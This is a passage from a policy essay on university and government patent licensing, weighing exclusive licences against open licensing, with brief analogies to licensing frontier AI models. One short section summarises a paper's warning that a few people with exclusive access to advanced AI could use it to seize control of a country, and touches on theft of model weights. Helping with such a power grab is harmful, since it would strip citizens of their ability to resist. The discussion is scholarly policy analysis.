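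Sharing is especially valuable for tools with many uses. Nobody can predict which laboratory will find the best application of a new way to edit genes, and an exclusive licensee will naturally focus on the markets it knows. It could sublicense other uses, but it may not recognise their value or may refuse to help a potential competitor. Arti Rai and Rebecca Eisenberg, in *Bayh-Dole Reform and the Progress of Biomedicine* (2003), therefore distinguished basic research tools from inventions close to becoming products. They accepted that patents can encourage companies to develop products, but thought the Bayh-Dole Act's "exceptional circumstances" standard made it too hard for funding agencies to keep research tools widely available.

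Exclusive rights can also accumulate until nobody can combine the inventions they cover. Michael Heller and Eisenberg called this an anticommons in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998) and compared it to Moscow after communism, where shops stood empty because too many parties had a say over each one, while traders sold goods from kiosks outside. A researcher who needs ten patented inventions must reach ten agreements. If each owner independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten agree is only about 35%. A university that offers the same nonexclusive licence to everyone removes only one of those negotiations.

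Some critics doubt that universities choose exclusivity to benefit the public. In *Universities* (2018), an article about the Bayh-Dole Act, Eisenberg and Robert Cook-Deegan argue that universities' behaviour as patent owners often seems to work against commercialisation and is hard to explain except as a pursuit of revenue. An exclusive licensee can pay higher royalties because it can charge higher prices, so a university that wants income has a reason to grant exclusivity even when the invention does not need it.

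None of this solves the problem in the first row of the table. If development costs 100 and competing firms each expect to lose 50, offering more licences will not help. The economist Dean Baker proposes that the public pay for development as well as research.

Baker (2016), in *Publicly Funded Clinical Trials*, proposed a pilot in which companies would compete for government contracts lasting eight to ten years. The winners would choose promising compounds, run clinical trials and take successful drugs through regulatory approval. They would have to publish all their results, and any manufacturer could sell an approved drug as a cheap generic from the start. *How We Fix This* (2017) compares this model to defence contracting, in which the government pays companies for research upfront. National Memo's *Medicines For The People* describes a bill by Representative Rashida Tlaib that would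 go further by creating a public institute within NIH that develops drugs itself.

Baker estimates in *Cheap Drugs Matter* that Americans spend more than $700 billion a year on pharmaceuticals that would cost about $150 billion without patents and similar protections. Part of the $550 billion difference would have to go to the government to pay for much of the research that drug companies now fund. Baker expects other benefits besides lower prices. A company that sells a drug for a hundred times its production cost has a strong incentive to exaggerate how safe and effective the drug is, and Baker blames this incentive for much of the opioid crisis. Publishing results immediately would also keep other researchers from repeating failed experiments, a kind of waste that Kitch relied on a patent owner to prevent.

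In the worked example, public funding would be cheaper than exclusivity at a 20% success rate. The government would need five attempts on average to get one success, at a total cost of 500, while buyers would pay a sole licensee 700 for the same product. If the government chose projects less well than companies do, and fewer than one in seven succeeded, each success would cost it more than 700 and public funding would lose its cost advantage. Buyers would still benefit from wider use at the lower price. But Baker's plan needs a legislature willing to pay for it, and a university with a patent and no development budget still has to decide whom to license.

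### The danger of concentrated control over AI

For frontier AI, supporters of wider licensing worry about power as well as price. A sole licensee of a very capable model could decide which businesses, researchers and governments may use it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a few people with exclusive access to advanced AI might use it to seize control of a country. Past coups have needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do much of their work, and opponents without comparable systems would find it harder to resist. The paper recommends giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities.

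Concentration can also weaken the supervision that advocates of custody hope for. An agency that depends on one company for an important service may hesitate to punish it, and if the agency does revoke the licence, there may be no other company ready to take over. Licensing several companies gives the agency an alternative. It also gives more people a chance to find a model's flaws and more organisations a chance to defend themselves.

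Hosted access only partly reconciles the two arguments, because the developer can still cut customers off, as OpenAI's dispute with Cursor showed. Customers gain independence only if more than one organisation can run a comparable model, which means more copies to protect. A licensor might choose a few well-secured holders. In the earlier calculation, moving from one holder to three raised the annual chance of theft from 5% to 14%. Whether the added risk is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the model is and how much harm a sole holder could do.

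### Exclusive licences with public conditions

A licensor can also grant exclusivity but limit how much the licensee earns from its monopoly. In the worked example, a firm needs to earn 500 from a success to break even, because 20% of 500 is 100. A sole licensee would earn 700, so the licensor could ask for concessions worth almost 200, such as lower prices or a shorter period of exclusivity, and the firm would still have a reason to invest.

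The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International (KEI) has turned this reasoning into detailed contract terms. *Examples of Terms that KEI has Recommended for Inclusion in NIH Licenses* (Cassedy, 2024) reports that KEI had commented on 114 proposed exclusive licences since 2015. It relies on the statutory test for exclusive licences on government-owned inventions. One proposed term would shorten exclusivity by a year for every $500 million of worldwide sales after the first $1 billion, so a drug with sales of $3 billion would lose four years. Another would prevent the company from charging Americans more than the median price in a group of large, wealthy economies. KEI would also leave poorer countries out of the exclusive territory so that other manufacturers could supply them.

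KEI treats such terms as a condition of exclusivity. In its comments on one proposed licence, KEI (2016) opposed granting it unless NIH accepted a list of them. KEI also wants licensees to publish what they spend on each clinical trial and how many units they sell in each country. A licensor that knows these figures can judge whether a company needs 500 from a success or would have invested for 300.

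Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a group that campaigns on university licensing, is closer to those who favour many licensees. UAEM's *Equitable Technology Access Framework* recommends nonexclusive licences as one way to limit monopolies. When a university grants exclusive rights, UAEM wants it to keep the right to intervene if the medicine remains unaffordable. The group also wants "reach-through" clauses, which would apply the same access terms to later uses of the technology, so that a licensee could not avoid them by transferring the rights or developing a new product.

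The group's best-known proposal is the Affordable Access Plan, a licence clause that followed a dispute over the price of Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug invented by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles. According to UAEM's *Access*, the clause requires the company to submit a plan for making its product affordable and available to underserved people around the world. Mendoza (2024) explains that the university reviews the plan when the product wins approval and can accept, reject or amend it. By then the university knows more about the product, but the company has had to invest without knowing what the university will accept.

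UAEM's *Tech Transfer on Trial Responsible Licensing Report* (2025), prepared by student attorneys at Georgetown University, argues for writing access terms into the licence early because the government has failed to enforce march-in rights. A company that accepts a condition when it signs can also account for it before investing.

Allen's coalition wants the government to withdraw an NIH policy that requires companies licensing the agency's inventions to plan for access. UAEM counts that policy as a success. The coalition objects that NIH could revoke a licence after a company has brought a drug to market, if officials decide that the company has missed a vague objective. Kitch similarly worried that officials who adjusted property rights case by case would intervene mainly in successful projects, whose profits have to pay for the failures.

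A licensor could reduce this uncertainty by using fixed formulas instead of discretion. KEI's sales thresholds are easier to predict than a judgment about whether a price is reasonable. But to set a formula, the licensor still has to know roughly how much it can ask for. If the true chance of success in the example were 15% instead of 20%, the firm would need about 667 to break even, and a condition that cost the firm 100 would stop the investment.

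### The 2026 debate over sharing profits

Thomas Woodson, a science policy researcher at Stony Brook University, wants the public to share in the profits. In *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?* (2026), he argues that the Act suited a period when the government mostly left business alone. Recent administrations have taken a more active role, even buying stakes in private companies. Critics such as the economist Mariana Mazzucato object that taxpayers bear the risks of research while companies keep the returns.

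Under Woodson's plan, a start-up that used a federally funded invention would pay nothing until it had recovered its own development costs. It would then pay the government perhaps 5–10% of its net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the original public funding. A company whose annual revenue passed a threshold such as $500 million would pay a larger share, perhaps 20% of profits. The payments would end when the initial patents expired. The money would go into a fund that could support research, pay for shared facilities or send dividends to taxpayers.

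The plan takes nothing from projects that fail, but it could still affect which projects investors support. In the worked example, a successful firm spends 100 and earns 700, so it appears to have made 600. If the government takes 20% of that, or 120, the expected profit of each new project falls from 40 to 16. An investor who backs five such projects will on average spend 500, get one success and make 200 overall. The payment of 120 takes 60% of that profit because the formula leaves out the cost of the four failures. Woodson could correct for this by letting companies recover more than their own costs before they pay. One of KEI's proposals would partly address it by letting NIH extend exclusivity in light of risk-adjusted research costs.

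Woodson's plan sets no conditions on price, access or safety, so it would compensate the public without giving patients cheaper drugs. Baker makes this objection in *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (2026), a set of replies published in Issues in Science and Technology, where Woodson's essay first appeared. Baker agrees that the Act needs reform but thinks Woodson "goes the wrong direction". Baker argues that a government that took a share of drug profits would gain from high prices and leave in place the monopolies that encourage companies to overstate their products' benefits. Baker would rather have the government fund drug development and predicts that its health programmes would then pay close to 90% less for the resulting drugs.

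Allen also replied to Woodson in the magazine. Woodson points to Israel, Singapore and other countries that run public investment funds. But in a separate paper, *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, Allen (2026) calls managing federal research like a government-run venture fund "a profoundly bad idea".

Profit-sharing would do little about the main dangers of AI, because money cannot undo the theft of a model's weights. An exclusive AI licence would need other conditions, such as safety tests before release, outside inspection and guaranteed access for public-interest users. The licensor would also have to check the licensee's security before handing over the weights, because if it discovers unsafe handling afterwards, it may be too late to act. Timing matters less with medicines, since a licensor that finds a drug too expensive can still demand a lower price.

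### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement between the three camps is about what happens after a licensor signs a licence. Even if they agreed on the evidence, they would probably still disagree about fairness.

| Factual question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| Would companies develop the invention without exclusive rights? | If they would, exclusivity raises prices for no benefit. If not, the licensor must offer exclusivity or somebody else must pay for development. |
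| Could a public body choose and manage development projects as well as companies do? | Baker's alternative to exclusivity depends on it. |
| Does exclusivity slow follow-on research? | If it does, the case for many licensees is strongest for broad tools, including AI models. |
| Do funders use the powers they reserve? | Conditions that nobody enforces protect nobody, though they may still worry investors. |
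| Do access clauses lower prices or increase supply for poor users? | If they do not, exclusivity with conditions may work much like ordinary exclusivity. |
| Do safety conditions still bind a company once it has the technology? | If they do not, giving a dangerous model to one licensee concentrates power without making the model safer. |

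## Whether inventions need an exclusive licensee to reach users

The best-known evidence that inventions need an exclusive licensee comes from before the Bayh-Dole Act, when the US government had licensed only about 5% of its 28,000 to 30,000 patents. Witnesses repeatedly gave Congress this figure, and advocates still rely on it. *Background on March-in Rights*, a briefing by the health-policy coalition CAHC, says the rate was low because funding agencies lacked an incentive to commercialise research.

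The figure is roughly correct, but the patents it covers were not typical of federally funded inventions. *Public Research and Private Development* (Eisenberg, 1996) traced the count to a government report for fiscal year 1976.

| Owner | Patents held | Patents licensed | Share licensed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 17,632 | 282 | Under 2% |
| Department of Health, Education, and Welfare | 325 | 75 | 23% |
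| All agencies | 28,021 | About 1,400, if the 5% figure is right | About 5% |

The Defense Department usually let contractors keep title to their inventions, so most of the patents it held covered inventions that contractors had declined to own, even though ownership would have given them exclusive rights. Other firms had little reason to license an invention that its own inventor had rejected. The health department was more reluctant to give up title, so it probably kept more of the promising inventions. Without the defence patents, the government's licensing rate roughly doubles, to 11%.

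David Mowery and Bhaven Sampat later repeated Eisenberg's objection. Kenney and Patton (2009), in *Reconsidering the Bayh Dole Act*, similarly wrote that Congress had passed the Act on minimal evidence. They proposed either giving ownership to the inventors or requiring universities to license every invention nonexclusively.

A count of licences also misses companies that used a government patent without a licence. In a 1968 study that Eisenberg cites, the consulting firm Harbridge House called it "common knowledge" that firms could do this. The count also leaves out discoveries that agencies published without patenting.

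Exclusivity may still have been necessary, especially for medicines. According to historical research by Roberto Mazzoleni, cited in *A Market Test for Bayh–Dole Patents* (Ayres and Ouellette, 2017), companies became keener on exclusive licences to NIH-funded inventions in the 1960s, after new regulations made it more expensive to bring a drug to market.

### How much work remains after the licence

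For *Proofs and Prototypes for Sale* (2001), Jensen and Thursby surveyed the licensing offices of 62 US research universities about their licensing in fiscal years 1991 to 1995. Of the inventions licensed, 48% were only a proof of concept, with no prototype. Another 29% had a prototype that worked only at laboratory scale. Only 12% were ready for practical use, and most of those were software or laboratory materials.

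Universities had not found a licensee for 61% of the inventions their researchers reported. The health department's 23% licensing rate looks better by comparison, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because universities count every reported invention and the department counted only patents.

The officers also believed that 71% of the licensed inventions could succeed only if the inventor kept working with the company. Companies put the share at 40% in a separate survey. The two groups were describing different sets of inventions, but universities may also overestimate how much a company needs their researchers.

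Jensen and Thursby modelled how a licence can keep the inventor involved. Inventors in their survey received 40% of licence income on average. If a company pays the university $100,000 when it signs, the inventor gets $40,000 whether or not she does any more work. If the company instead promises royalties that would total $1 million from a successful product, she gets $400,000 if the product succeeds and nothing if it fails. If her help raises the chance of success from zero to 20%, it is worth $80,000 to her on average. Royalties also add to the cost of each unit, which discourages production. A share in the company can keep her involved without this drawback.

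This is a good argument for paying inventors by results, but a weaker one for exclusivity. In the model, the university does not need a patent, because no company would attempt development without the inventor. The survey also did not measure how often competitors could cheaply copy the finished product, the condition that would make exclusivity necessary.

*How Do University Inventions Get into Practice?* (2002), by Jeannette Colyvas and colleagues, presents case studies of eleven inventions from Columbia and Stanford. In most cases, people in industry knew about the research before the university started marketing it. Exclusive rights mattered most for early-stage inventions and much less for those that companies could use almost immediately. Eleven cases are too few to establish how common each pattern is, and Columbia and Stanford are much better at licensing than most universities.

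Early-stage inventions may need exclusivity the most, but they are also the hardest to match with the right company. Jensen and Thursby mention a Columbia glaucoma treatment whose inventor and exclusive licensee seem to have disagreed about how to develop it. The university could not easily turn to another company.

An offer of exclusivity may also fail to attract a developer. Stanford's licensing office, OTL, describes a 2004 invention that might have reduced the risk of heart attacks. Several companies expressed interest, and the office began negotiating an exclusive licence with one. By 2009 the company had lost interest, and the office had abandoned all the patents, on which it had spent more than $90,000.

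### The Cohen-Boyer licence

The most famous university licence of the period, for gene splicing, was nonexclusive. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to splice a gene from one organism into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and can be made to produce the corresponding protein, such as human insulin. Cohen and Boyer published the method, and Stanford applied for a patent in 1974. Many laboratories were using gene splicing before the first patent was granted in December 1980.

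Stanford, which managed the patents for both universities, offered the same licence to any company. Academic researchers did not need one. In 1981 a company paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year after that. It also owed royalties of 10% on basic materials for gene splicing, such as enzymes, while the rate on finished products, such as drugs, fell as sales grew.

| Annual sales of a finished product | Royalty rate |
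|---|---|
| First $5 million | 1% |
| Next $5 million | 0.75% |
| Anything above $10 million | 0.5% |

The maker of a drug with sales of $100 million a year would have owed Stanford $537,500 in royalties, just over half of one percent. Stanford also offered extra credit against future royalties to companies that signed by mid-December 1981, and 73 signed.

By the time the Cohen-Boyer patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had licensed them, according to Maryann Feldman, Alessandra Colaianni and Connie Kang Liu in *Lessons from the Commercialization of the Cohen-Boyer Patents* (2007). The companies had sold an estimated $35 billion of products and paid the universities $255 million.

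Companies did not need exclusive rights to the Cohen-Boyer gene-splicing method because it already worked. A competent biologist could learn it from the published papers, so no company had to spend years developing it and then risk a competitor copying the result. The expensive work was in developing particular drugs, and a company could obtain separate patents on those. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, wanted an exclusive licence to the method but went ahead without one. It produced human insulin, which its partner Eli Lilly brought to market in 1982. The low fees made signing a licence more attractive than challenging the patents in court.

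Eisenberg doubts that the patents led to any product that companies would not have developed if the method had been free. Ayres and Ouellette go further and treat most nonexclusive licences as a sign that the university should not have patented the invention. If companies are willing to use an invention without protection from competitors, charging them for it only adds to their costs. The universities could reasonably defend the income by replying that the fees were small and paid for research and education, but that does not show that the patents helped anyone use gene splicing.

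Cohen-Boyer earned an exceptional amount. Stanford OTL's *OTL overview* lists only three big winners among some 10,000 inventions since 1970. Cohen-Boyer, Google and a set of antibody patents together brought in about $1.1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion Stanford had earned by 2014. It was less unusual for Cohen-Boyer to be licensed widely. Mowery and colleagues, cited by Ayres and Ouellette, found that three universities had also licensed biotechnology research tools widely, and that the licences raised revenue without speeding up the tools' use.

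### When an exclusive licensee stops work

An exclusive licensee can also keep an invention from users by not commercialising it. *Shirking, sharing risk and shelving* (Dechenaux, Thursby and Thursby, 2009) calls this "shelving". Some companies sign in good faith and later find that launching the product would cost too much. Others want the licence only to stop competitors from developing a product that would threaten one of their own.

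Nobody knows how common shelving is. In the survey of 62 universities, 18% of licensing offices reported problems with it despite their best efforts. The question was open-ended, so other offices may have had the same problems without mentioning them. In the survey of companies, 46% of the university inventions they licensed had failed, slightly under half of them for purely technical reasons. Roughly a quarter of the licensed inventions therefore failed at least partly for other reasons, such as cost or weak demand. A different company might have succeeded with some of them.

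Dechenaux and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out which licence terms would discourage shelving. An annual fee can persuade a company that has stopped investing in an invention to give it back. Suppose the company sees a 5% chance that the product will still earn it $10 million. The licence is worth $500,000 to the company, so it will keep the licence if that is free. With an annual fee of $600,000, the company would do better to return the licence, and the university could look for someone else. But if the fee is too high, no company will sign.

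A university needs different licence terms to guard against a company that wants to block competitors. If a genuine developer values the licence at $2 million, the university can charge nearly that much upfront. That fee would deter a company that would protect only $1 million of existing profits by blocking the invention, but not one that would protect $5 million. Raising the fee further would drive away the genuine developer before it deterred the second company.

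In that situation, the university must be able to take the licence back. The model's solution is to charge nothing upfront and require large payments once the technology works. A company that only wants to block the invention may sign, but it will do no work and miss its first milestone. The university can then offer the invention to a second company, which has reason to suspect that the first never tried. If the first company had clearly tried hard, the second would probably conclude that the invention did not work.

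The threat is credible only if the university is willing to end the licence and can find another company. Licensing offices end licences usually because the company has missed payments or milestones. Finding a replacement may be harder, since Jensen and Thursby found that only 22% of licences had attracted more than one bidder. Dechenaux and colleagues did not test whether licences with the recommended terms led to less shelving. Nonexclusive licensing mostly avoids the problem, because the university can license another company without ending the first company's licence.

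### What the economic-impact figures leave out

Supporters of the Act also point to its economic results. *Federal Tech-Transfer Law Pays Tremendous Dividends as Research Universities Spark Regional Economies*, published in June 2025 by the Washington think tank ITIF, credits university technology transfer with up to $1 trillion of US GDP between 1996 and 2020. It also counts 141,000 patents, 18,000 start-ups and more than 200 new drugs and vaccines.

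The $1 trillion is the top of a range, starting at $333 billion, that Lori Pressman and colleagues calculated for two trade groups, AUTM and BIO. They estimated companies' sales from the royalties that universities received, so the estimate depends heavily on the royalty rate they assumed. Royalties of $1 million imply sales of $50 million at a rate of 2%, but only $20 million at 5%. Even the highest estimate comes to about $40 billion a year, well under 1% of the US economy.

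A more serious problem is that these figures include sales of every product on which a company pays royalties, even products it would have developed without a licence. The method would have counted the sales of Cohen-Boyer licensees in full, even if Eisenberg is right that the patents made no difference to them. It also assumes that new products do not displace existing ones. To measure the Act's effect, researchers would need to know what would have happened to the same inventions under government ownership or open publication.

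The growth in university patents since 1980 does not settle the question either. *Bayh Dole Patent Trends* (2023), from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that patents covered by the Act rose from 1,635 in 1981 to 7,911 in 2020. But they never exceeded 2.6% of US patents in a year, because other patenting grew too. The National Research Council points out that courts also expanded what inventors could patent, including engineered organisms and software. Federal research budgets grew as well. Morriss and Meiners, who describe the Act's results as mixed, report that NIH's budget rose from $3.4 billion in 1980 to $42.7 billion in 2021, far faster than inflation.

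There is better evidence that universities became more interested in licensing. Thursby and Thursby analysed data from 65 universities and concluded that licensing had grown mainly because researchers and administrators were more willing to license and companies relied more on outside research, and less because the research itself had changed. The Act may well have encouraged this willingness, but more licensing does not necessarily lead to more products.

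The impact figures could also be too low in some respects. A vaccine can be worth far more to patients than its price, and royalties do not reflect the difference. Nor do they reflect most of the other ways universities help industry, such as publishing research and training scientists. The figures show that licensed university inventions are commercially important, but a licensor cannot use them to determine whether a particular invention needs exclusivity.

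### Offering nonexclusive licences first

Ayres and Ouellette propose a way to test whether an invention needs an exclusive licensee. Before a university could grant full exclusive rights to a federally funded invention, it would have to offer a nonexclusive licence for a small fee that covered the cost of the patent. If a company agreed to develop the invention on those terms, the university would have to give free nonexclusive licences to anyone else who wanted them.

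If no company agreed, the university would hold an auction in which companies competed to accept the least exclusivity. They could bid on how many years they needed or how much revenue they had to earn before competitors could enter. Ayres and Ouellette prefer a revenue limit in theory because a successful product would reach it quickly, whereas a company with a fixed ten-year term could keep its monopoly for the full term however much it earned. But a revenue limit would require the university to check the company's sales, so a time limit might be easier to administer.

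The market test would be stricter than the finding about nonexclusive licensing that Congress required for government-owned inventions until 2000. An agency could make that finding by predicting what companies would do, but under the market test a university would have to ask them.

The proposal would affect fewer inventions than licence statistics suggest. Between 60% and 65% of the licences that universities reported from 2009 to 2013 were nonexclusive, but one popular invention can account for hundreds of them. Jensen and Thursby counted inventions instead and found that about three-quarters of licensed inventions were licensed exclusively, at least within a field of use. Ayres and Ouellette would let an interested company trigger the test, so universities would not have to run it for inventions that nobody else wants.

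The test works best when several companies are interested. A company that expects no competition can refuse a nonexclusive licence that would be profitable and wait for a better offer. Since most university licences attract only one bidder, this could happen often. The auction would not help much in those cases, because a sole bidder has little reason to ask for less exclusivity than it wants.

A company could also cheat by accepting a nonexclusive licence with no intention of developing the invention, which would prevent the university from offering exclusivity to a competitor that needed it. Ayres and Ouellette suggest diligence milestones to deter this. But the university might have to wait for the company to miss a milestone before it could offer an exclusive licence, and by then the patent would be closer to expiring.

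Even an honest acceptance could be misleading. A packaging firm would accept a nonexclusive licence to the antibacterial coating described earlier, even though an implant maker would still need exclusivity. The university could avoid this problem by testing each field of use separately.

Universities may not want to run the test, because it would force them to give away the inventions that many companies would have paid to use. In the survey of licensing offices, 98% said revenue was at least moderately important to them. A funding agency would probably have to make the test a condition of its grants.

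### Which inventions need exclusivity

The need for exclusivity depends mainly on how much a company must still spend and how easily competitors could copy the result.

| Kind of invention | Is an exclusive licence likely to be necessary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New drug compound | Usually, unless somebody else pays for the trials | Clinical trials are expensive and copying the drug is cheap |
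| Research method or material | Rarely | Users can adopt it directly and protect the products they make with it |
| Component or method for electronics | Rarely | Products use many patented inventions, and companies often adopt a method without seeking a licence |
| Software | Sometimes, for a start-up with an unproven idea | Most software needs little further development, but investors may want protection from larger firms |
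| Early-stage device or material | It depends on the remaining cost | Testing and manufacturing costs vary widely |

Drugs are the strongest case for exclusivity, but a company can also get exclusivity from sources other than the university's patent. US law prevents generic manufacturers from relying on a company's trial data for several years after a new drug is approved, and the company may hold its own patents on the final product. A licensor should therefore ask how much protection the company would have without an exclusive licence to the original invention.

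Electronics companies may see even a nonexclusive licence as a burden. Stanford's licensing office reports that large physical-science companies often regard one as a tax on their products, because their profit margins are low and each product may involve many patents. Carnegie Mellon University sued the chipmaker Marvell for using a patented method without permission and received $750 million in a settlement. Marvell evidently did not need exclusive rights to put the method into its chips.

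The law professor Mark Lemley sees no reason to think exclusivity is necessary outside drugs and biotechnology, even for medical devices. Ayres and Ouellette consider this too sweeping. Google may be an exception, since established search companies such as Yahoo! and AltaVista had shown no interest in licensing its founders' technology. A start-up seeking investors for an idea that larger competitors have rejected may need assurance that those competitors cannot adopt it later.

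By these criteria, a finished frontier AI model usually resembles the Cohen-Boyer method more than a new drug compound, because it already works and each company that builds on it can protect its own software and customer data. Exclusivity may be justified for a use that needs expensive testing, such as diagnosing disease, but the licensor could limit the exclusive license to that field. Shelving a model would also do harm sooner than shelving most patents, because a model can become outdated within months. A milestone two years after signing would come too late for the licensor to offer the model to anyone else.

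## Whether exclusivity slows later research and competition

An exclusive licence can bring a product to market and still deprive the public of research that others would have done with the same invention. Congress acknowledged this danger in 2000, when it amended the Bayh-Dole Act's statement of policy. The current wording, which Contreras reprints, calls for free competition "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery". Economists have since measured how much later work exclusivity prevents, but their studies cover three things that are easy to confuse.

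A patent owner can stop others from using an invention but may choose not to. An exclusive licence passes that control to one firm. Restricting access means withholding something researchers need, such as a laboratory mouse, a cell line or a database, or supplying it only on strict terms. A company can do this without a patent, and owning a patent does not require it.

| Example | Patent | Exclusive licence | Restricted access |
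|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Boyer gene splicing | Yes | No | No |
| Celera's gene sequences, 2001–2003 | Mostly just applications | No | Yes, by contract |
| Harvard's Oncomouse before 1999 | Yes | Yes, to DuPont | Yes |
| GPT-3 in 2020 | Of little importance | Yes, to Microsoft | Yes, OpenAI kept the weights secret |

### Restricted access to genes and mice

In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome in competition with the publicly funded Human Genome Project. The public project posted its data online within 24 hours of producing it. Celera disclosed a draft in 2001 under a contract that let academics use the data for free in noncommercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project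 sequenced that gene too, and by 2003 the project had sequenced them all.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera held as intellectual property with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009 scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers per Celera gene and 2.1 per gene in the other group. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

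Celera's contract did not cause all of this gap. The public project had prioritized genes with known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so the genes left to Celera were less promising on average. When Williams accounted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap fell to 20–30%.

Williams also compared Celera genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict when it was sequenced. Researchers eventually published about as much each year on both groups, but they still knew less about how the genes Celera had held longer affect health and other traits. The gap was consistent with the permanent loss of a year's research.

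Williams suspects that the timing of negotiations partly explains why a contract that let academics work freely had such an effect. Suppose a diagnostic test would cost $5 million to develop and earn $8 million. A company that negotiates with Celera before it starts can walk away unless it keeps more than $5 million. If it negotiates afterwards, it has already spent the money and can't recover it by walking away. An even split of the $8 million would give it $4 million, a loss of $1 million, so a company that foresees this will not develop the test. Negotiating early would solve the problem, but companies in chemicals and pharmaceuticals agreed only 23% of licences in advance, according to a survey that Williams cites.

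The public may still have gained from Celera's work. After the company began competing to sequence the genome, the Human Genome Project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and having the genome two years earlier could have been worth more than the research the contract discouraged. Williams suggests that a public body could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its data, which would have rewarded the company without restricting anyone's use of the data.

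DuPont's terms for genetically engineered mice affected academics more directly. The company had developed Cre-lox mice, in which researchers can switch a gene on in particular types of cell. It also held an exclusive licence from Harvard for the Oncomouse, which is predisposed to cancer. According to an account quoted by Mowery, Thompson and Ziedonis (2014) in *Does University Licensing Facilitate or Restrict the Flow of Knowledge and Research*, DuPont set a high price per Oncomouse, restricted breeding, and demanded oversight of publications and a share of any commercial breakthrough. In 1998 and 1999 NIH reached agreements with DuPont that made both kinds of mice much easier for academics to obtain.

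In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) tracked research that built on the papers describing each mouse, before and after the agreements. Their comparison group included knock-out mice, in which scientists have turned off a single gene. Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues explain in a separate article that knock-out mice came from the University of Utah and were also patented, but that nobody enforced those patents against academics. The agreements changed access to DuPont's mice while the patents on them stayed in force.

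Citations to papers on the newly available mice rose by 20–40% relative to the comparison group, according to an early draft that Williams cites. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field and that the work became more varied. A summary by the American Economic Association, which published the study, explains that laboratories hesitate to pay a high upfront cost to test an unusual idea that may lead nowhere. Expensive access therefore favours proven ideas. Easier access did not reduce the number of new engineered mice, so there was no sign that the agreements had discouraged people from creating them. Most of the creators were academics, however, and a company that depends on sales might react differently.

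### Patents without restricted access

In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams tested whether patents on human genes had the same effect as Celera's contract. They compared genes in successful US patent applications with genes in rejected applications. They also used differences in leniency among patent examiners, which make an applicant's success depend partly on luck. On average, patents had no important effect on later scientific papers, clinical trials or diagnostic tests.

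In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied patents that a court had struck down. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, assigns three judges to each case at random, and some judges are more inclined than others to find a patent invalid. The random assignment let them separate the effect of losing a patent from the qualities of the invention. Later applicants must still cite a relevant patent after a court invalidates it, so citations continue to show who is building on the invention.

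Invalidating a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The increase began only two years after the decision, which suggests that it came from new research rather than publicity about the case. Galasso and Schankerman found a strong effect in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, but none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology. The additional citations came from small firms and went entirely to patents that large firms had owned. Records of new products, which were available only for medical instruments and drugs, confirmed the pattern in those two fields.

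These results apply to patents valuable enough for companies to fight over in an appeal court. They also describe what happens when an owner loses a patent after the invention exists. Some inventors might not have done the work if they had never expected a patent.

### What happens after a university grants an exclusive licence

Researchers know less about exclusive licences than about patents, because universities do not have to publish their licences. The University of California gave several economists access to its records, and the results do not fit the simple view that exclusivity drives other researchers away. Kyriakos Drivas, Zhen Lei and Brian Wright studied patents that the university had licensed exclusively within a territory or field of use. As Mowery and colleagues report, they found that companies without a licence cited those patents more often after the university had licensed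 them. Drivas and colleagues think that a company's willingness to pay for exclusive rights signalled to others that the area was worth exploring.

Mowery and colleagues found something similar in scientific papers. They matched 728 of the university's patents to papers by the same inventors and compared papers linked to licensed patents with similar papers linked to unlicensed ones. In the second and third years after the licence, the licensed group received about 25% more citations.

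Research tools showed the opposite pattern. Mowery and colleagues classed inventions as likely tools if they had a material transfer agreement, a contract under which one laboratory sends another a cell line, an animal or a similar material. Citations to papers on these inventions fell by about 30% after licensing, although the sample was small, so the size of the fall is uncertain. One scientist at a start-up told them that the company would refuse to share its materials with another company that wanted them for the same purpose. The published version of the study, *University licensing and the flow of scientific knowledge* (Thompson, Ziedonis and Mowery, 2018), describes the overall effect of licensing on citations as positive but modest.

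About 97% of the licensing activity that Mowery and colleagues studied was exclusive. Their comparison is therefore mainly between granting an exclusive licence and granting none, so a licensor choosing between exclusive and nonexclusive terms cannot use it to determine whether a nonexclusive licence would have encouraged more research.

Kwon (2024), in *Transfer of university patents and its impact on follow-on invention*, studied 913 patents that 107 US universities transferred to firms between 2000 and 2013. An outright transfer gives a firm even more control than an exclusive licence. Other firms produced more follow-on inventions after a transfer, but Kwon found no evidence that the recipients did. This fits poorly with Kitch's theory that a single owner will develop an invention further, although the recipients may have spent their money on testing and manufacturing, which produce few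 patents.

Citations to a patent may also rise because competitors that cannot get a licence invent a different way to do the same thing and cite the original patent when they apply for their own. That counts as follow-on invention in these studies, but some of the effort may only duplicate what the licensee already has.

### When governments opened patents to everyone

Two twentieth-century episodes come closer to testing exclusive control against open licensing. In both, the US government made patents available to other firms on terms the patent owners would not otherwise have offered.

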